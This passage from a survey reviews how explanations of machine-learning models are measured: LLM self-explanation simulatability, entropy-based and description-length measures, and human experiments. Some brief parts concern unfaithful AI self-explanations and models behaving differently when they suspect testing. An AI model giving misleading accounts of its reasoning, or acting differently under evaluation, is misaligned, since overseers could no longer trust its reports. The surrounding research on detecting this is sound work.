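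*Counterfactual Simulatability of LLM Explanations for Generation Tasks* (Limpijankit, Chen and colleagues, 2025) extended the scores to longer texts. A reader can't predict the exact wording of a summary, so the researchers split each explanation into small claims, such as "the summary includes the key event", and counted how many held for a new text. Precision was 0.81 to 0.89 for news summaries but only 0.51 to 0.59 for medical suggestions. The medical figures are less reliable, because the program split only 57% of those explanations correctly. The news figures may overstate how good the explanations are, since almost any summary includes the key event.

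Precision has no baseline, so it can't show how much of the prediction came from the explanation. A reader who sees only the model's original answer may already predict many of the others. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, therefore compare accuracy with and without the explanation:

normalized simulatability gain = (accuracy with − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without).

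If an explanation raises accuracy from 0.80 to 0.86, the gain is 0.06/0.20 = 30%, so it removes 30% of the errors.

They tested 18 language models on 7,000 pairs of cases, such as two patients whose records differed in at most two features. Five language models, some of them among the 18, made the predictions. The gain ranged from 11% to 37% across the models tested, and from 6% for moral dilemmas to 43% for diabetes across subjects. Between 5% and 15% of explanations left all five predictors wrong. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 chose to let a car continue towards four men instead of swerving into four women, and cited a principle of not intervening. When the sexes were swapped, it chose to swerve.

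The gain only partly measures what a model reveals about itself. When Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one from a different model that had given the same answer, the gain fell by 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points. About nine-tenths of it remained, presumably because any sensible explanation tells the predictor something about the task.

The form of an explanation can matter more than who wrote it. In *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, Hong and Roth (2026) gave GPT-5-mini a passage and a model's answer to one question about it, then asked it to predict the model's answer to a second question. The table shows how many percentage points each kind of explanation added to the share of predictions that matched exactly.

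| Explanation | Llama-3-8B | Mistral-7B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step-by-step reasoning | 24.0 | 18.4 | 22.3 |
| Most important sentence | 16.9 | 9.9 | 14.7 |
| Most important sentence and words | 8.9 | 8.1 | 8.8 |
| Justification after the answer | 3.2 | 2.8 | 4.5 |
| Important features in fluent prose | 1.7 | 2.2 | 2.4 |
| Most important word | −0.3 | −1.1 | 0.6 |

Naming the most important words as well as the sentence reduced the gain for all three models, so adding true information can make an explanation less useful. Llama's step-by-step reasoning also improved predictions of the other two models' answers by 18.2 points on average, three-quarters of the improvement for Llama's own answers. Most of the reasoning's value therefore came from what it conveyed about the passage.

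All these gains were measured with language models as readers, and people may benefit much less. In an earlier study, *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (Hong and Roth, 2026), 28 people predicted GPT-4's answers to yes-or-no questions. Explanations raised their accuracy only from 61.4% to 63.4%, which could be due to chance, but raised their average confidence from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale. By the formula above, the gain is about 5%. When language models did the predicting, accuracy rose by about 15 percentage points for a strong model and 30 for a weak one, although part of this may come from guessing more often. The language model agreed with people's predictions only about 60% of the time.

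People's accuracy without explanations also depended on the type of follow-up question, ranging from 36% when the question reversed an assumption to 82% when it replaced a word such as "all" with "some". Unless instructed otherwise, a predictor may give the correct answer instead of the model's. The prompt in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) includes an explicit warning against this.

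### Edits to real conversations

Many tests plant a hint in the question, such as a professor's supposed opinion, and ask whether removing it would change the answer. In *Would this change your answer?* (2026), Karvonen, Ong and colleagues instead looked for odd behaviour in response to real users' prompts. For example, the language model Gemma misstated the range of a random-number function in 26 of 30 responses. After the researchers renamed the function's inputs from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", Gemma made this error in 1 of 30.

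A predictor then had to judge whether such an edit would change the behaviour. An edit counted as making a difference if it shifted the behaviour's frequency by at least 50 percentage points, and as making none if the shift was at most 15. The researchers gave the predictor access to three tools that describe a network's internal activity, including sparse autoencoders. Across two target models and predictors from three companies, predictors did no better with any of the tools than with the conversation alone. The tools' output usually included both the edited words and the behaviour, but rarely connected them. For one tool, the output explicitly included the causal link for only 0.6% of the edits that made a difference.

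Predicting the results of these edits is a substitute for harder cases. The predictions aren't useful in themselves, because anyone with access to the model can make the edit and see what happens. Karvonen and colleagues regard failure at these predictions as a bad sign for answering questions that no edit can settle, such as whether a model behaved well because it suspected it was being tested. Nobody knows the highest possible score, because some edits may have effects that can't be predicted without trying them.

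Developers can also train models to do better on such tests. *Self-CTRL* (2026) proposes rewarding explanations that let an outside reader predict the model's behaviour, but notes that a predictable model can still have a bad policy, such as refusing prompts if and only if they contain the word "bomb". Karvonen and colleagues trained models to predict whether an edit would change their own behaviour, and the models did almost as well as a much stronger outside predictor. Training them to write explanations worked less well. The new explanations helped weak predictors but misled strong ones with confident, specific claims that were often wrong.

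## Measuring what an explanation tells a particular reader

A loan officer who knows the lender's points table learns nothing from the sentence "Your high debt counted against you", but the refused applicant may learn a lot. No measure computed from the explanation alone can capture this difference, because both readers get the same words. Zhong therefore distinguishes what an analyst can inspect from what a recipient can understand, and several formal definitions include the reader as a variable. Many of these definitions use entropy to measure how uncertain the reader still is about the model's output, whereas Bhatt and colleagues use it to measure how evenly the attribution shares are spread.

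### The uncertainty a reader has left

Let ŷ be the model's prediction and u what the reader knows about a case. The conditional entropy H(ŷ|u) is the average entropy of the predictions within each group of cases that share the same u, weighted by group size. The table shows the results for the 32 equally likely combinations of the applicant's and the reference applicant's values, 11 of which lead to a refusal.

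| What the reader knows about an applicant | Uncertainty left about the decision (bits) |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.928 |
| Savings | 0.925 |
| Debt | 0.848 |
| Income | 0.448 |
| Income and debt | 0.239 |
| All five features | 0 |

Learning whether the debt is high removes 0.08 bits of uncertainty for a reader who knows nothing else, 0.21 bits for a reader who knows the income, and none for a reader who already knows the debt. So prior knowledge can make a fact more or less informative. Rao (2025) notes in *The Limits of AI Explainability* that Jung and Nardelli proposed grading explanations by how much they reduce uncertainty, given the user's background knowledge.

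The figures in the table assume that the reader knows how often the lender refuses each kind of applicant, which few applicants know. The last row is zero even if the reader can't add up the points. Conditional entropy is therefore the least uncertainty anyone could have with this information, and a real reader may have much more.

Zhang, Karakasidis and colleagues (2020), in *Explainable Empirical Risk Minimization*, use conditional entropy to train models. They define subjective explainability as

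E = C − H(ŷ|u),

where C is a constant without any meaning of its own. The "user signal" u can be anything a person contributes about a case, such as a survey answer or a measurement of brain activity. Training then minimizes

average error + λ × estimated H(ŷ|u).

With λ = 0, this is ordinary training. A larger λ favours predictions that someone who knows the user's signal u could anticipate. For linear regression, Zhang and colleagues replace the entropy with a quantity that increases with it, the average of (prediction − αu)². They fit α along with the model's weights, so the penalty is small when the predictions are close to a multiple of u.

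A model can also lower the penalty by varying its predictions less. A lending model that refuses everyone has a conditional entropy of zero for every user. For a linear model with one feature, Zhang and colleagues show that requiring a minimum explainability amounts to capping the slope. Halving the slope lowers the entropy by exactly one bit, although the user knows no more than before. The entropy also depends on the unit of the prediction, so switching a temperature forecast from Celsius to Fahrenheit adds 0.85 bits.

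They tried the method on two tasks, but no people supplied the user signals. The first task was to predict a day's maximum temperature in Nuuksio, Finland, from its minimum. The user signal was the true maximum plus a little noise. As they relaxed the explainability requirement, the error fell until the slope reached its best value, as the formula implies.

The second task was to detect hate speech and offensive language in tweets. The signal was whether a tweet contained any of the five words most frequent in inappropriate tweets. A decision tree checked this signal first and could then make up to two more checks. It classified 92.9% of test tweets correctly. Zhang and colleagues describe the limit as 2 bits of conditional entropy, but a yes-or-no prediction never has more than 1 bit, so every classifier meets it and only the limit on depth had any effect. They don't report the accuracy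 of an ordinary tree or of always answering "inappropriate", so the restriction's effect on accuracy is unknown.

### How much information survives simplification

The reduction in uncertainty about one thing from learning another is called mutual information:

I(A; B) = H(A) − H(A|B).

Nguyen and Rodríguez Martínez, who introduced effective complexity, use mutual information to grade the features in which an explanation is written. Let X be the original input, Z the simplified features and Y the label. A low I(X; Z) means that the features are simple and broad, because many inputs share the same description. A high I(Z; Y) means that the features retain much of the information about the label. An explanation of the loan model that describes applicants only by income and debt keeps 2 of the 5 bits about the applicant and 0.69 of the 0.93 bits about the decision.

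They tested this on a decision tree that identifies which of 12 copyists wrote a passage of a twelfth-century Bible. They explained one of its predictions with LIME, which fits a simple linear model around a single input. The last column shows how well the linear model fitted the tree's output (1 is a perfect fit).

| Features given to LIME | I(X; Z) | I(Z; Y) | Fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 8.80 | 0.49 | 0.13 |
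| Three random features overwritten | 3.70 | 0.51 | 0.39 |
| Values grouped into ranges | 0.92 | 0.41 | 0.09 |

Overwriting features can't add information about the label, so the rise in I(Z; Y) from 0.49 to 0.51 must be an estimation error. In this case, overwriting also destroyed the distance between columns, which the tree had used, and LIME then misjudged whether some features counted for or against the prediction. Yet the resulting explanation had the best fit. Grouping the values gave the lowest I(Z; Y), but produced an explanation closer to the tree's rules than the one with overwritten features. Nguyen and Rodríguez Martínez conclude that mutual information does not necessarily reflect how inaccurate an explanation is. They intend their metrics for choosing which explanations to test on people.

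*Interpretive Efficiency* (2025) proposes another such score, which measures how well a form of presentation expresses the information relevant to a task. Neither calculation requires specifying a reader, so each score is the same for the loan officer and the applicant.

### Information bounds from an adversary

Mutual information is hard to estimate when the inputs are images, because it requires modeling how often every possible part of an image occurs. *Interpretability Guarantees with Merlin-Arthur Classifiers* (Wäldchen, Sharma and colleagues, 2024) derives a lower bound on it from error rates, which are easier to measure. One program, Merlin, selects a small part of each input, and a second, Arthur, must name the class from that part alone.

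High accuracy does not guarantee that the selected parts are informative, because the two programs can develop a code. Suppose that all pictures of boats and islands contain both sea and sky. Merlin could select the sea in every boat picture and the sky in every island picture. Arthur would always be right, although neither part reveals anything about the class. A third program, Morgana, therefore selects parts that might lead Arthur to name the wrong class, such as the sky in a boat picture. Arthur isn't told which program selected the part and may answer "Don't know", so the code no longer works.

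The precision of a part is the share of inputs containing it that belong to the same class. Wäldchen and colleagues show that

average mutual information ≥ H(class) − h(average precision),

where h(p) is the entropy of a coin that lands heads with probability p. With two equally common classes, a precision of 0.5 guarantees nothing, 0.9 guarantees 0.53 bits and 0.99 guarantees 0.92 bits, out of a possible 1.

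They then bound precision itself:

precision ≥ 1 − c − ks / (1 − c + ks/B).

Here c is the share of a class that Arthur fails to recognize from Merlin's selections, and s is the share on which Morgana fools him, each measured on the class where it is larger. B is the size of the larger class divided by that of the smaller, and k is the asymmetric feature correlation divided by Morgana's success rate relative to Merlin's. This correlation is high when features spread over many inputs in one class are concentrated in a few inputs in the other.

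Their example has two classes of seven pictures. The first class contains six pictures of one fish each and one picture of six fruits. The second contains six pictures of one fruit each and one picture of all six fish. Each fish appears once in each class, so it has a precision of 0.5 and carries no information about the class. But the code "fish means the first class, fruit means the second" classifies 12 of the 14 pictures correctly. The example's asymmetric feature correlation is 6.

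Suppose c and s are both 5%, the classes are equally common, and Morgana is as successful as Merlin. A correlation of 1 then guarantees a precision of at least 0.90 and at least 0.53 bits of information, while a correlation of 6 guarantees only 0.71 and 0.13 bits. Wäldchen and colleagues can't currently check whether a complex dataset has a low correlation, so they assume it does. In tests on pairs of handwritten digits, the measured precision was always above the bound calculated with this assumption. The bound was close to the measured precision when Merlin could select many pixels, but far below it when he could select few.

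In another test, they used census data to train the programs to accept only men for a job, and penalized Merlin for selecting the feature "sex". When Arthur wasn't penalized for being fooled by Morgana, Merlin and Arthur used a code in which Merlin selected education for men and working hours for women. When Arthur also had to resist Morgana, Merlin selected "sex" again despite the penalty. With a stronger penalty for selecting "sex", Merlin avoided it, but accuracy fell to 45%, close to chance.

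The bound concerns the true class and applies to any reader who knows how often each part occurs in each class. The proofs cover only data with two classes. Arthur is a neural network, so the experiments don't show whether a person would recognize anything in the selected pixels.

### Bits per second

Schmidt and Biessmann (2019), in *Quantifying Interpretability and Trust in Machine Learning Systems*, measure the information that people actually pick up. They ask people to label cases, with or without an explanation, and compute

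information transfer rate = I(people's labels; model's labels) / average response time.

If two labels are equally common and people are equally likely to err on either, 90% agreement with the model corresponds to 0.53 bits per answer and 80% agreement to 0.28 bits. A reader who reaches 90% at 5 seconds per answer scores 0.11 bits per second, and one who reaches 80% at 2 seconds per answer scores 0.14, so the less accurate reader scores higher. That ranking may suit a company that pays people to label thousands of product descriptions, but it is unlikely to suit a hospital. Mutual information also doesn't distinguish agreement from disagreement, so a reader who disagrees with the model 90% of the time gets the same score as one who agrees 90% of the time.

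In their experiment, crowdworkers on Mechanical Turk sorted books into nine categories by their descriptions and judged whether film reviews were positive or negative. Some workers saw plain text, while others saw the text with three words highlighted, chosen either by LIME or by a simpler method based on the covariance between each word's presence and the model's predictions. None of the workers saw the predictions.

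| Task | Highlights | Correct | Seconds | Bits per second, model's labels | Bits per second, true labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Books | None | 61.7% | 8.67 | 0.156 | 0.165 |
| Books | LIME | 64.5% | 8.10 | 0.179 | 0.187 |
| Books | Covariance | 65.9% | 8.12 | 0.189 | 0.197 |
| Reviews | None | 78.0% | 8.91 | 0.020 | 0.028 |
| Reviews | LIME | 81.7% | 7.18 | 0.045 | 0.047 |
| Reviews | Covariance | 84.5% | 6.66 | 0.072 | 0.060 |

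Both kinds of highlight raised the rate on both tasks, and the covariance method did best. In a separate experiment with the books, highlighting random words lowered the rate by 4.5%, so the improvement depends on which words are highlighted.

The table suggests that rates are hard to compare across tasks, although Schmidt and Biessmann say the measure makes such comparisons easier. People were less accurate on books than on reviews and took about as long, yet their rates on books were several times higher. An answer with nine options can carry up to 3.17 bits, while a yes-or-no answer can carry only 1. The unit also affects how large an improvement looks. Schmidt and Biessmann report that explanations more than doubled productivity, because the rate for true review labels rose from 0.028 to 0.060. By the table's averages, the number of correctly labelled reviews per minute rose from about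 5.3 to 7.6, or 45%.

The workers' task was to find the correct label, not to predict the model's. Because the model was right about 87% of the time on both tasks, anything that helped workers find the correct label would also make their answers match the model's more often. A higher transfer rate is therefore weak evidence that they understood the model.

To detect people who follow the model too closely, Schmidt and Biessmann divide the rate for the model's labels by the rate for the true labels. A ratio above 1 is meant to indicate too much trust. It was 1.215 for reviews with covariance highlights and below 1 in every other case, so the explanation that raised the transfer rate most was also the one that drew people towards the model's mistakes. Both rates are divided by the same response time, which cancels out, so the ratio doesn't reflect how long people take, although Schmidt and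 Biessmann present it as if it does. *Are we measuring trust correctly in explainability, interpretability, and transparency research?* (2022) argues that the ratio measures agreement instead of reliance. It suggests hiding the model's decision and asking people whether they would rather rely on the model or on themselves.

### Interpretability relative to a target

Dhurandhar, Iyengar and colleagues (2017), in *A Formal Framework to Characterize Interpretability of Procedures*, propose a definition that would cover all kinds of explanation and reader. They call the reader the target model. It can be a person, a linear model or anything else that performs a task with a measurable error. A procedure that gives the target some information is δ-interpretable if

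target's error with the information ≤ δ × target's error without it.

A smaller δ is better. In the main example, the target is a linear model that predicts people's healthcare costs from 32 groups of diagnoses. Its average error was 103.64% of the mean cost. A selection procedure added 19 of the 264 finer diagnosis categories that a more complex model used, which reduced the error to 95.83%, so δ is 0.925. The complex model's error was 96.52%, slightly higher than the improved target's. This is possible because δ measures whether the information helps with the task, not whether it describes the complex model, so information from an oracle that had never used the complex model would count just as much.

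The only example with a human target is an engineer at a semiconductor plant. After reading a list of at most four rules learned from production data, the engineer found and fixed a problem with gas flows. The share of wafers within specification rose from 80% to 81%, so the share outside it fell from 20% to 19%, which gives a δ of 0.95. The example doesn't include a comparison with an engineer who lacked the list.

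Dhurandhar and colleagues add a second number for robustness, γ, which compares how much the target's error grows on altered inputs with and without the information. Lower values are better. Three of their five examples have a γ of 0, but only because those examples included no robustness test.

The definition orders procedures by δ for the same target, task and data, so it does not support comparisons between targets, such as the linear model's 0.925 and the engineer's 0.95. The longer version, *TIP* (2017), stresses that the target must remain in the same class of models after receiving the information. Anyone can calculate δ for a computer model by running it twice, but measuring δ for people requires an experiment whose result can't be predicted from the definition.

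Other definitions rely on what the reader expects the model to do. According to *Foundations of Interpretable Models* (2025), Kim, Khanna and Koyejo suggested in 2016 that a method is interpretable if a user can correctly and efficiently predict its results. *Actionable Interpretability Must Be Defined in Terms of Symmetries* (2026) formalizes this by translating the model's terms into the user's. For instance, the lender's −16 might translate to "refused" and a debt of £12,000 to "high debt". The user can predict the model if they can form a mental model whose predictions match the translated outputs.

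*The Standard Interpretable Model* (2026) assumes a user with a formal language and limited computing capacity. It requires the model to attach the same meaning to each concept as the user does, and to combine concepts only in ways the user can reason about. Barceló and colleagues' definition also depends on computational difficulty, but it compares classes of models without reference to a user. Applying the newer definitions to an actual applicant would require finding out what "high debt" means to that person and which combinations of concepts they can reason about.

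### The largest region with one answer

*Identifying the Most Explainable Classifier* (Mullins, 2019) compares classifiers by geometry, without considering the reader. Each case is a point in a space with one dimension per feature. An explanation of its label is a ball that contains the point and no points with a different label. A larger ball is a more general explanation, so the coverage of a point is the radius of the largest such ball, or infinity if the radius has no limit.

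Mullins proves that a classifier with at least two labels has infinite coverage at every point not on a boundary only if a single flat boundary divides the space into two halves, as in a linear classifier. On either side of a flat boundary, a ball containing a given point can grow forever as its centre moves away from the boundary. A curved boundary limits the size of the balls containing at least some points.

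The result depends on using balls as explanations. If the features extend without limit in both directions, the rule "Refuse anyone who earns £30,000 or less and owes £12,000 or more" applies to a region with a right-angled corner. For an applicant one unit inside both limits, the largest ball that contains them and stays within the region has a radius of only 3.4 units. A weighted sum of a thousand features has infinite coverage, so by this standard it is more explainable than a rule with two conditions. If explanations were boxes, a single unlimited box would cover everyone the rule refuses.

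Finite radii also change when the features are rescaled, for example from pounds to thousands of pounds, but infinite coverage stays infinite. The proof's only assumption about readers is that a ball is a simple explanation. Mullins gives no general procedure for computing coverage and notes that the regions of a neural network have no clear geometric description.

### The shortest description

Rao measures an explanation's complexity by its Kolmogorov complexity, K, the length in bits of the shortest computer program that produces the same outputs. An explanation must be a function from inputs to outputs, so a rule qualifies but a list of feature scores doesn't. Rao represents the reader only by a number k, and counts an explanation as interpretable if K ≤ k. Rao also defines the smallest error that any explanation of at most k bits can have, and the fewest bits needed to keep the error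 below a given level.

The main theorem is that any explanation significantly simpler than the model must differ from it on at least one input. This is close to true by definition, because if the two agreed on every input, they would be the same function and have the same shortest program. The theorem doesn't show that the difference matters, since it could affect only one applicant in a billion, or only a combination of values that never occurs.

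No program can compute K for every function. K also depends on the programming language, though changing the language alters it by at most a fixed number of bits. That difference is negligible for a huge model but may exceed the length of a short explanation. The shortest program may also be useless to a person. The rule "Refuse applicant number n if the n-th digit of π is even" is very short, but nobody could apply it to applicant 1,000,000 in their head.

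Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues (2026), in *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability*, work with description length too, but they give the reader a separate term. They want to break a neural network into parts that a person can understand one at a time and then combine. Their total is

description length = representation cost + interpretation cost.

The representation cost, which depends only on the model, is the number of bits needed to describe the parts and their connections. The interpretation cost is the number of bits needed to relate the parts to the reader's concepts. Gauderis and colleagues prove that the sum of the two is at least the length of the shortest version of the resulting explanation. They propose minimizing this sum while keeping the explanation's errors below a chosen limit.

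Suppose a new way of dividing up a network lowers the representation cost from 1,000 to 600 bits. For an engineer who knows similar networks, the interpretation cost rises from 200 to 500 bits, so the total falls from 1,200 to 1,100. For a newcomer, the interpretation cost rises from 200 to 700 bits, so the total rises to 1,300. The new division is an improvement only for the engineer. Gauderis and colleagues' parsimony criterion requires the saving in representation cost to be at least as large as the increase in interpretation cost.

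They also prove that compressing the representation always helps if the code is chosen so that representations with shorter descriptions never have a higher interpretation cost for the reader. This condition assumes a link between brevity and understanding that itself needs testing. They support the assumption with a conjecture that people can understand most of the important behaviour of capable models, though the theorems don't depend on the conjecture. The representation cost can be computed once somebody has fixed a code, but they offer no procedure for measuring the interpretation cost.

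It is also unclear what should be described. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) presents a method for finding short descriptions of the parameters that matter for a given input, while sparse autoencoders are used to find short descriptions of the network's activity. The paper acknowledges that researchers ultimately want a short description of the computation itself, and that the length of the parameters' description is only a proxy for the length of that one.

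Gauderis and colleagues concede that standard description lengths assume a reader with unlimited computing power, which is a poor model of a person. They point to epiplexity, a measure, proposed in 2026, of how much structure an observer with limited computing power can extract.

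## Testing a measure against people

Gauderis and colleagues can prove that compression helps a reader only by assuming that shorter descriptions are easier to understand. Most proxy measures rest on a similar assumption. Researchers can test such an assumption by changing an explanation's score on the measure, keeping everything else as similar as possible, and checking whether people do better.

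### Designing the experiment

Suppose we want to know whether lower entropy makes a points table easier to use. One group of participants gets the lender's table, which deducts 8, 4, 2, 1 and 1 points for the five problems an applicant can have. Another group gets a more even table, which deducts 4, 3, 3, 3 and 3. The entropy is 1.875 bits for the uneven table and 2.31 bits for the even one, but both have five rows, the same layout and a total of 16 points. With either table, the lender refuses anyone who loses more than 10 points. Participants see new applicants, each with some of the five problems, and say what the lender decides. The table determines the right answer to each question.

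The choice of applicants can bias the result. Of the 32 possible combinations of problems, 11 lead to a refusal under the uneven table and 6 under the even one. Someone who always answered "loan granted" would be right 66% of the time with the uneven table and 81% with the even one, so the even table would seem easier despite its higher entropy. Showing equal numbers of refusals and grants removes this advantage.

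With balanced applicants, a person who looked only at the problem worth the most points would be right 88% of the time with the uneven table and 71% with the even one. A person who added up all the points would always be right with either table. The experiment could therefore find an effect of entropy among people in a hurry and none among people who take their time. Experimenters should record both accuracy and time, because people can slow down to avoid mistakes. Schmidt and Biessmann's bits per second combines the two, but reporting them separately also shows which one changed.

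To show whether an explanation helps at all, an experiment also needs a group that gets none, and ideally a group that gets a placebo, an explanation with no new information. Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025), in *Beyond Satisfaction*, used both. They asked 189 Americans to choose the best age for hypothetical people to start claiming Social Security, the US state pension. In ten practice rounds, everyone learned the best answer after choosing. A third of the participants also received a useful explanation, a third received a placebo, and the rest received no explanation. All participants then completed ten test rounds without help.

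The group with useful explanations made smaller errors in the test than the placebo group (p = 0.0025), but its advantage over the group without explanations could be due to chance (p = 0.07). It earned higher bonuses than both other groups, though the bonus treated all errors of four years or more as equally bad. Participants found the placebo as satisfying as the useful explanations, so ratings alone would have missed the difference in performance. Comparing only the two kinds of explanation would have overstated the evidence that explanations help.

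### Longer rules, new concepts and repeated terms

Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019) tested several kinds of complexity separately in *Human Evaluation of Models Built for Interpretability*. They used decision sets, collections of independent rules. To keep participants from using prior knowledge, they wrote rules about what to feed aliens or which medicines to give them. One rule might recommend dairy or vegetables if the alien is calm, or if it is rainy and the alien is grumpy. A dictionary listed the foods or medicines in each category.

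There were three experiments, each with a recipe version and a medical version:

- **Length:** the set had 2, 5 or 10 lines, and each line recommended 2 or 5 categories.
- **New concepts:** the set used 1, 3 or 5 combinations of conditions as building blocks. It either defined each one on a separate line and then referred to it by name, or spelled it out wherever it was needed.
- **Repetition:** the facts about the alien appeared 2, 3, 4 or 5 times in a set of six lines.

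Participants did three tasks with each set of rules. In simulation, they chose a recommendation that fitted the rules. In verification, they checked whether a given recommendation fitted the rules. In the counterfactual task, they said whether changing one fact about the alien would change the answer to that check. After each question, they rated its difficulty from 1 to 5. The table shows the estimated effect of each change to the rules. The times include only correct answers.

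| Change to the rules | Seconds, medical | Seconds, recipes | Difficulty, medical | Difficulty, recipes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One more line | +1.2 | +1.0 | +0.05 | +0.05 |
| One more category per line | +2.4 | +1.6 | +0.12 | +0.12 |
| One more new concept | +6.0 | +5.9 | +0.18 | +0.25 |
| Concepts spelled out instead of named | −13.0 | −7.9 | −0.23 | −0.12 |
| One more repetition | +1.9 | +0.9 | +0.06 | +0.07 |

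After a correction for the large number of tests, new concepts significantly slowed people down in both versions. Greater length did so in only one version, and repetition in neither. Longer sets and sets with more new concepts also felt harder to people in both versions. None of the three changes significantly affected accuracy, which Lage and colleagues attribute to their instructions to put accuracy before speed. An earlier experiment of the same kind, *How do Humans Understand Explanations from Machine Learning Systems?* (2018), also found clear effects on time and little effect on accuracy.

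By these estimates, going from 2 lines to 10 adds 8 or 9 seconds, while going from one new concept to five adds about 24. According to the longer technical report, *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation* (2019), participants had to use every new concept to find the answer but could skip a line once they saw that its conditions didn't apply. This explains part of the difference, and it supports Otero and Freitas's decision to count the conditions behind one prediction instead of all the conditions in the model.

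Naming a concept added 8 to 13 seconds, although the researchers had expected it to save time. The names were new to the participants and each appeared only twice in the rules, so looking up the definition may have taken longer than reading the conditions twice. A clinician who already knows what "neurological disorder" means doesn't need to look it up. This result is a reason for caution about scores such as that of Islam and colleagues, which improves when several features become one chunk.

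The pattern was similar for all three tasks, although people took 9 to 21 seconds longer to answer counterfactual questions than simulation questions and got more of them wrong. Lage and colleagues suggest that researchers could save money by using only simulation. That seems reasonable for comparing rule sets, but all three tasks consist of working through written rules, so similar results don't show that simulation can replace a task such as finding a model's mistakes. Lage and colleagues also wrote only one rule set for each combination of settings. If the set with five concepts was awkward in some other way, that would also affect the estimates.

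### When the proxies disagree

Choosing the most interpretable of several accurate models requires knowing which proxy to trust. For example, a lender's decision tree might apply up to five tests, one for each of the lender's features, and classify half of the remaining applicants after each test. It applies 1.9 tests on average. Another tree always applies three tests, chosen from a total of seven, all on income or debt. The first tree is simpler by average path length and total size, but the second uses fewer features.

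In *Human-in-the-Loop Interpretability Prior*, Lage, Ross and colleagues (2018) studied how much such disagreements matter. They trained 500 decision trees on each of three datasets and 250 neural networks on a fourth, keeping only models above a minimum accuracy. They ranked the models by four proxies: average path length, average number of different features on a path, number of nodes, and number of features used anywhere in the model. For the networks, they calculated these proxies on small trees that approximated the network near a given input. The best model by one proxy sometimes ranked far down the list by another. In simulations, calculating the right proxy from a few cases was better than calculating the wrong one precisely.

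This suggests timing people on a few cases instead of relying on a proxy. Lage and colleagues did so for trees that classified mushrooms as edible or poisonous, and for trees that predicted incomes from census data:

1. Show people a tree and some cases, and measure how long they take to work out the tree's answers.
2. Estimate the times for the untested trees, assuming that trees which rely on similar features take similar times.
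3. Test the tree with the lowest plausible time, which is its estimated time minus one standard deviation.
4. Repeat.

After ten rounds, people were about as fast with the selected trees as with the trees that scored best on the proxies. The search found a tree with few nodes and short paths for the mushroom data, and one with few features for the census data. The researchers conclude that different proxies may matter for different datasets.

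However, they ran the search only once per dataset, with machine-learning researchers as participants, so the difference between the datasets may be chance. The screen also listed an applicant's or mushroom's values only for the features in the tree, so a tree with fewer features gave people less to read besides the tree itself. Another layout might have favoured a different proxy. The method tests ten trees instead of 500, but it finds only what is fastest for these people and this task.

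### A simple model that people correct less often

Being able to predict a model is useful if it helps people decide when to rely on it. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) tested this in four experiments with 3,800 crowdworkers in total. Participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with the help of a linear model. The model used either two features (bathrooms and floor area) or eight, and its coefficients were either visible or hidden, which made four groups. The first two experiments also had a fifth group with no model.

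Everyone saw the same eight facts about each apartment, and the two models' rounded predictions matched for all but one apartment in the main comparison. Differences between the groups that saw a model therefore came almost entirely from how the model looked. In the first two experiments, participants guessed what the model would predict, saw its prediction, and then estimated the price themselves.

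People predicted the model's output best when it had two features and visible coefficients. They did worst when it had eight features and visible coefficients, even worse than people who couldn't see the coefficients. A feature count alone would not reflect this, because it is the same whether the coefficients are visible or hidden.

On ordinary apartments, people followed the visible two-feature model no more closely than the hidden eight-feature one. They would have been more accurate if they had copied the model. The researchers included a one-bedroom apartment with three bathrooms to test whether people would notice a large error. The model added $350,000 for every bathroom, so its prediction was far too high.

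| Experiment | Participants | What was different | Correction of the large error when coefficients were visible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,250 | Actual New York prices | Worse |
| 2 | 750 | Prices a tenth as high, close to the US median | Worse |
| 3 | 1,000 | People gave their own estimate before meeting the model | No clear difference |
| 4 | 800 | Half the participants saw a warning about unusual apartments | Worse without the warning, no clear difference with it |

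Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest two causes. The coefficients may have distracted people from the odd number of bathrooms. People who could predict the model well had also just written down a price that was too high, and may have stayed close to it. If so, being able to simulate the model made its mistakes harder to correct. Staying close to that price can't be the whole explanation, because the fourth experiment left out the guessing step and the effect still appeared when there was no warning.

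These results support using few features to help people predict the output of a linear model whose coefficients they can see, but not the claim that people will make better use of a model with fewer features. The experiments involved laypeople and one kind of model. The two-feature groups also knew six facts that their model ignored, which may have affected how much they trusted it.

### What people learn from five kinds of explanation

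A careful reader can work out every answer from a points table or a rule set. Explanations of neural networks usually leave gaps, so simulation tests also measure how well people generalize from them. Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, tested five kinds of explanation: LIME, anchors, prototypes (the most similar known case), a series of small edits that leads to a counterfactual, and a combination of all four. Their networks classified film reviews as positive or negative and predicted whether people in census records earned more than $50,000.

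The test cases differed from the explained examples, because a LIME explanation includes the model's predicted probability and would give away the answer. Half of the test cases were ones the model got wrong, so participants couldn't succeed by giving the true label. Participants also had to answer every question. Otherwise, a very narrow rule could have looked good because people answered only when it applied.

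In the forward test, participants studied 16 examples, predicted the model's output for new cases, studied the same examples again with explanations, and repeated the predictions. In the counterfactual test, they predicted the output for edited inputs, first without explanations of the original predictions and then with them. The table combines both tests and shows the change in accuracy in percentage points, with 95% confidence intervals, and the average rating from 1 to 7 for how well the explanation showed the model's reasons.

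| Explanation | Change, reviews | Change, census | Rating, reviews | Rating, census |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | +1.0 ± 9.6 | +11.3 ± 8.8 | 4.78 | 5.36 |
| Anchors | +1.7 ± 9.4 | +5.0 ± 8.6 | 3.86 | 4.99 |
| Prototypes | +3.7 ± 9.7 | +1.7 ± 10.1 | 4.45 | 4.20 |
| Edits | −1.9 ± 13.3 | +5.3 ± 10.1 | 3.85 | 4.61 |
| Combination | +3.8 ± 11.1 | +0.3 ± 10.3 | 4.47 | 5.10 |

Only LIME on the census data clearly improved accuracy. When the researchers grouped the results by type of test, prototypes improved counterfactual predictions by 9.5 points. Two of the twenty comparisons were therefore significant, and chance alone would produce one on average. Practice may also have contributed, since participants saw the same material twice and no group repeated the test without explanations.

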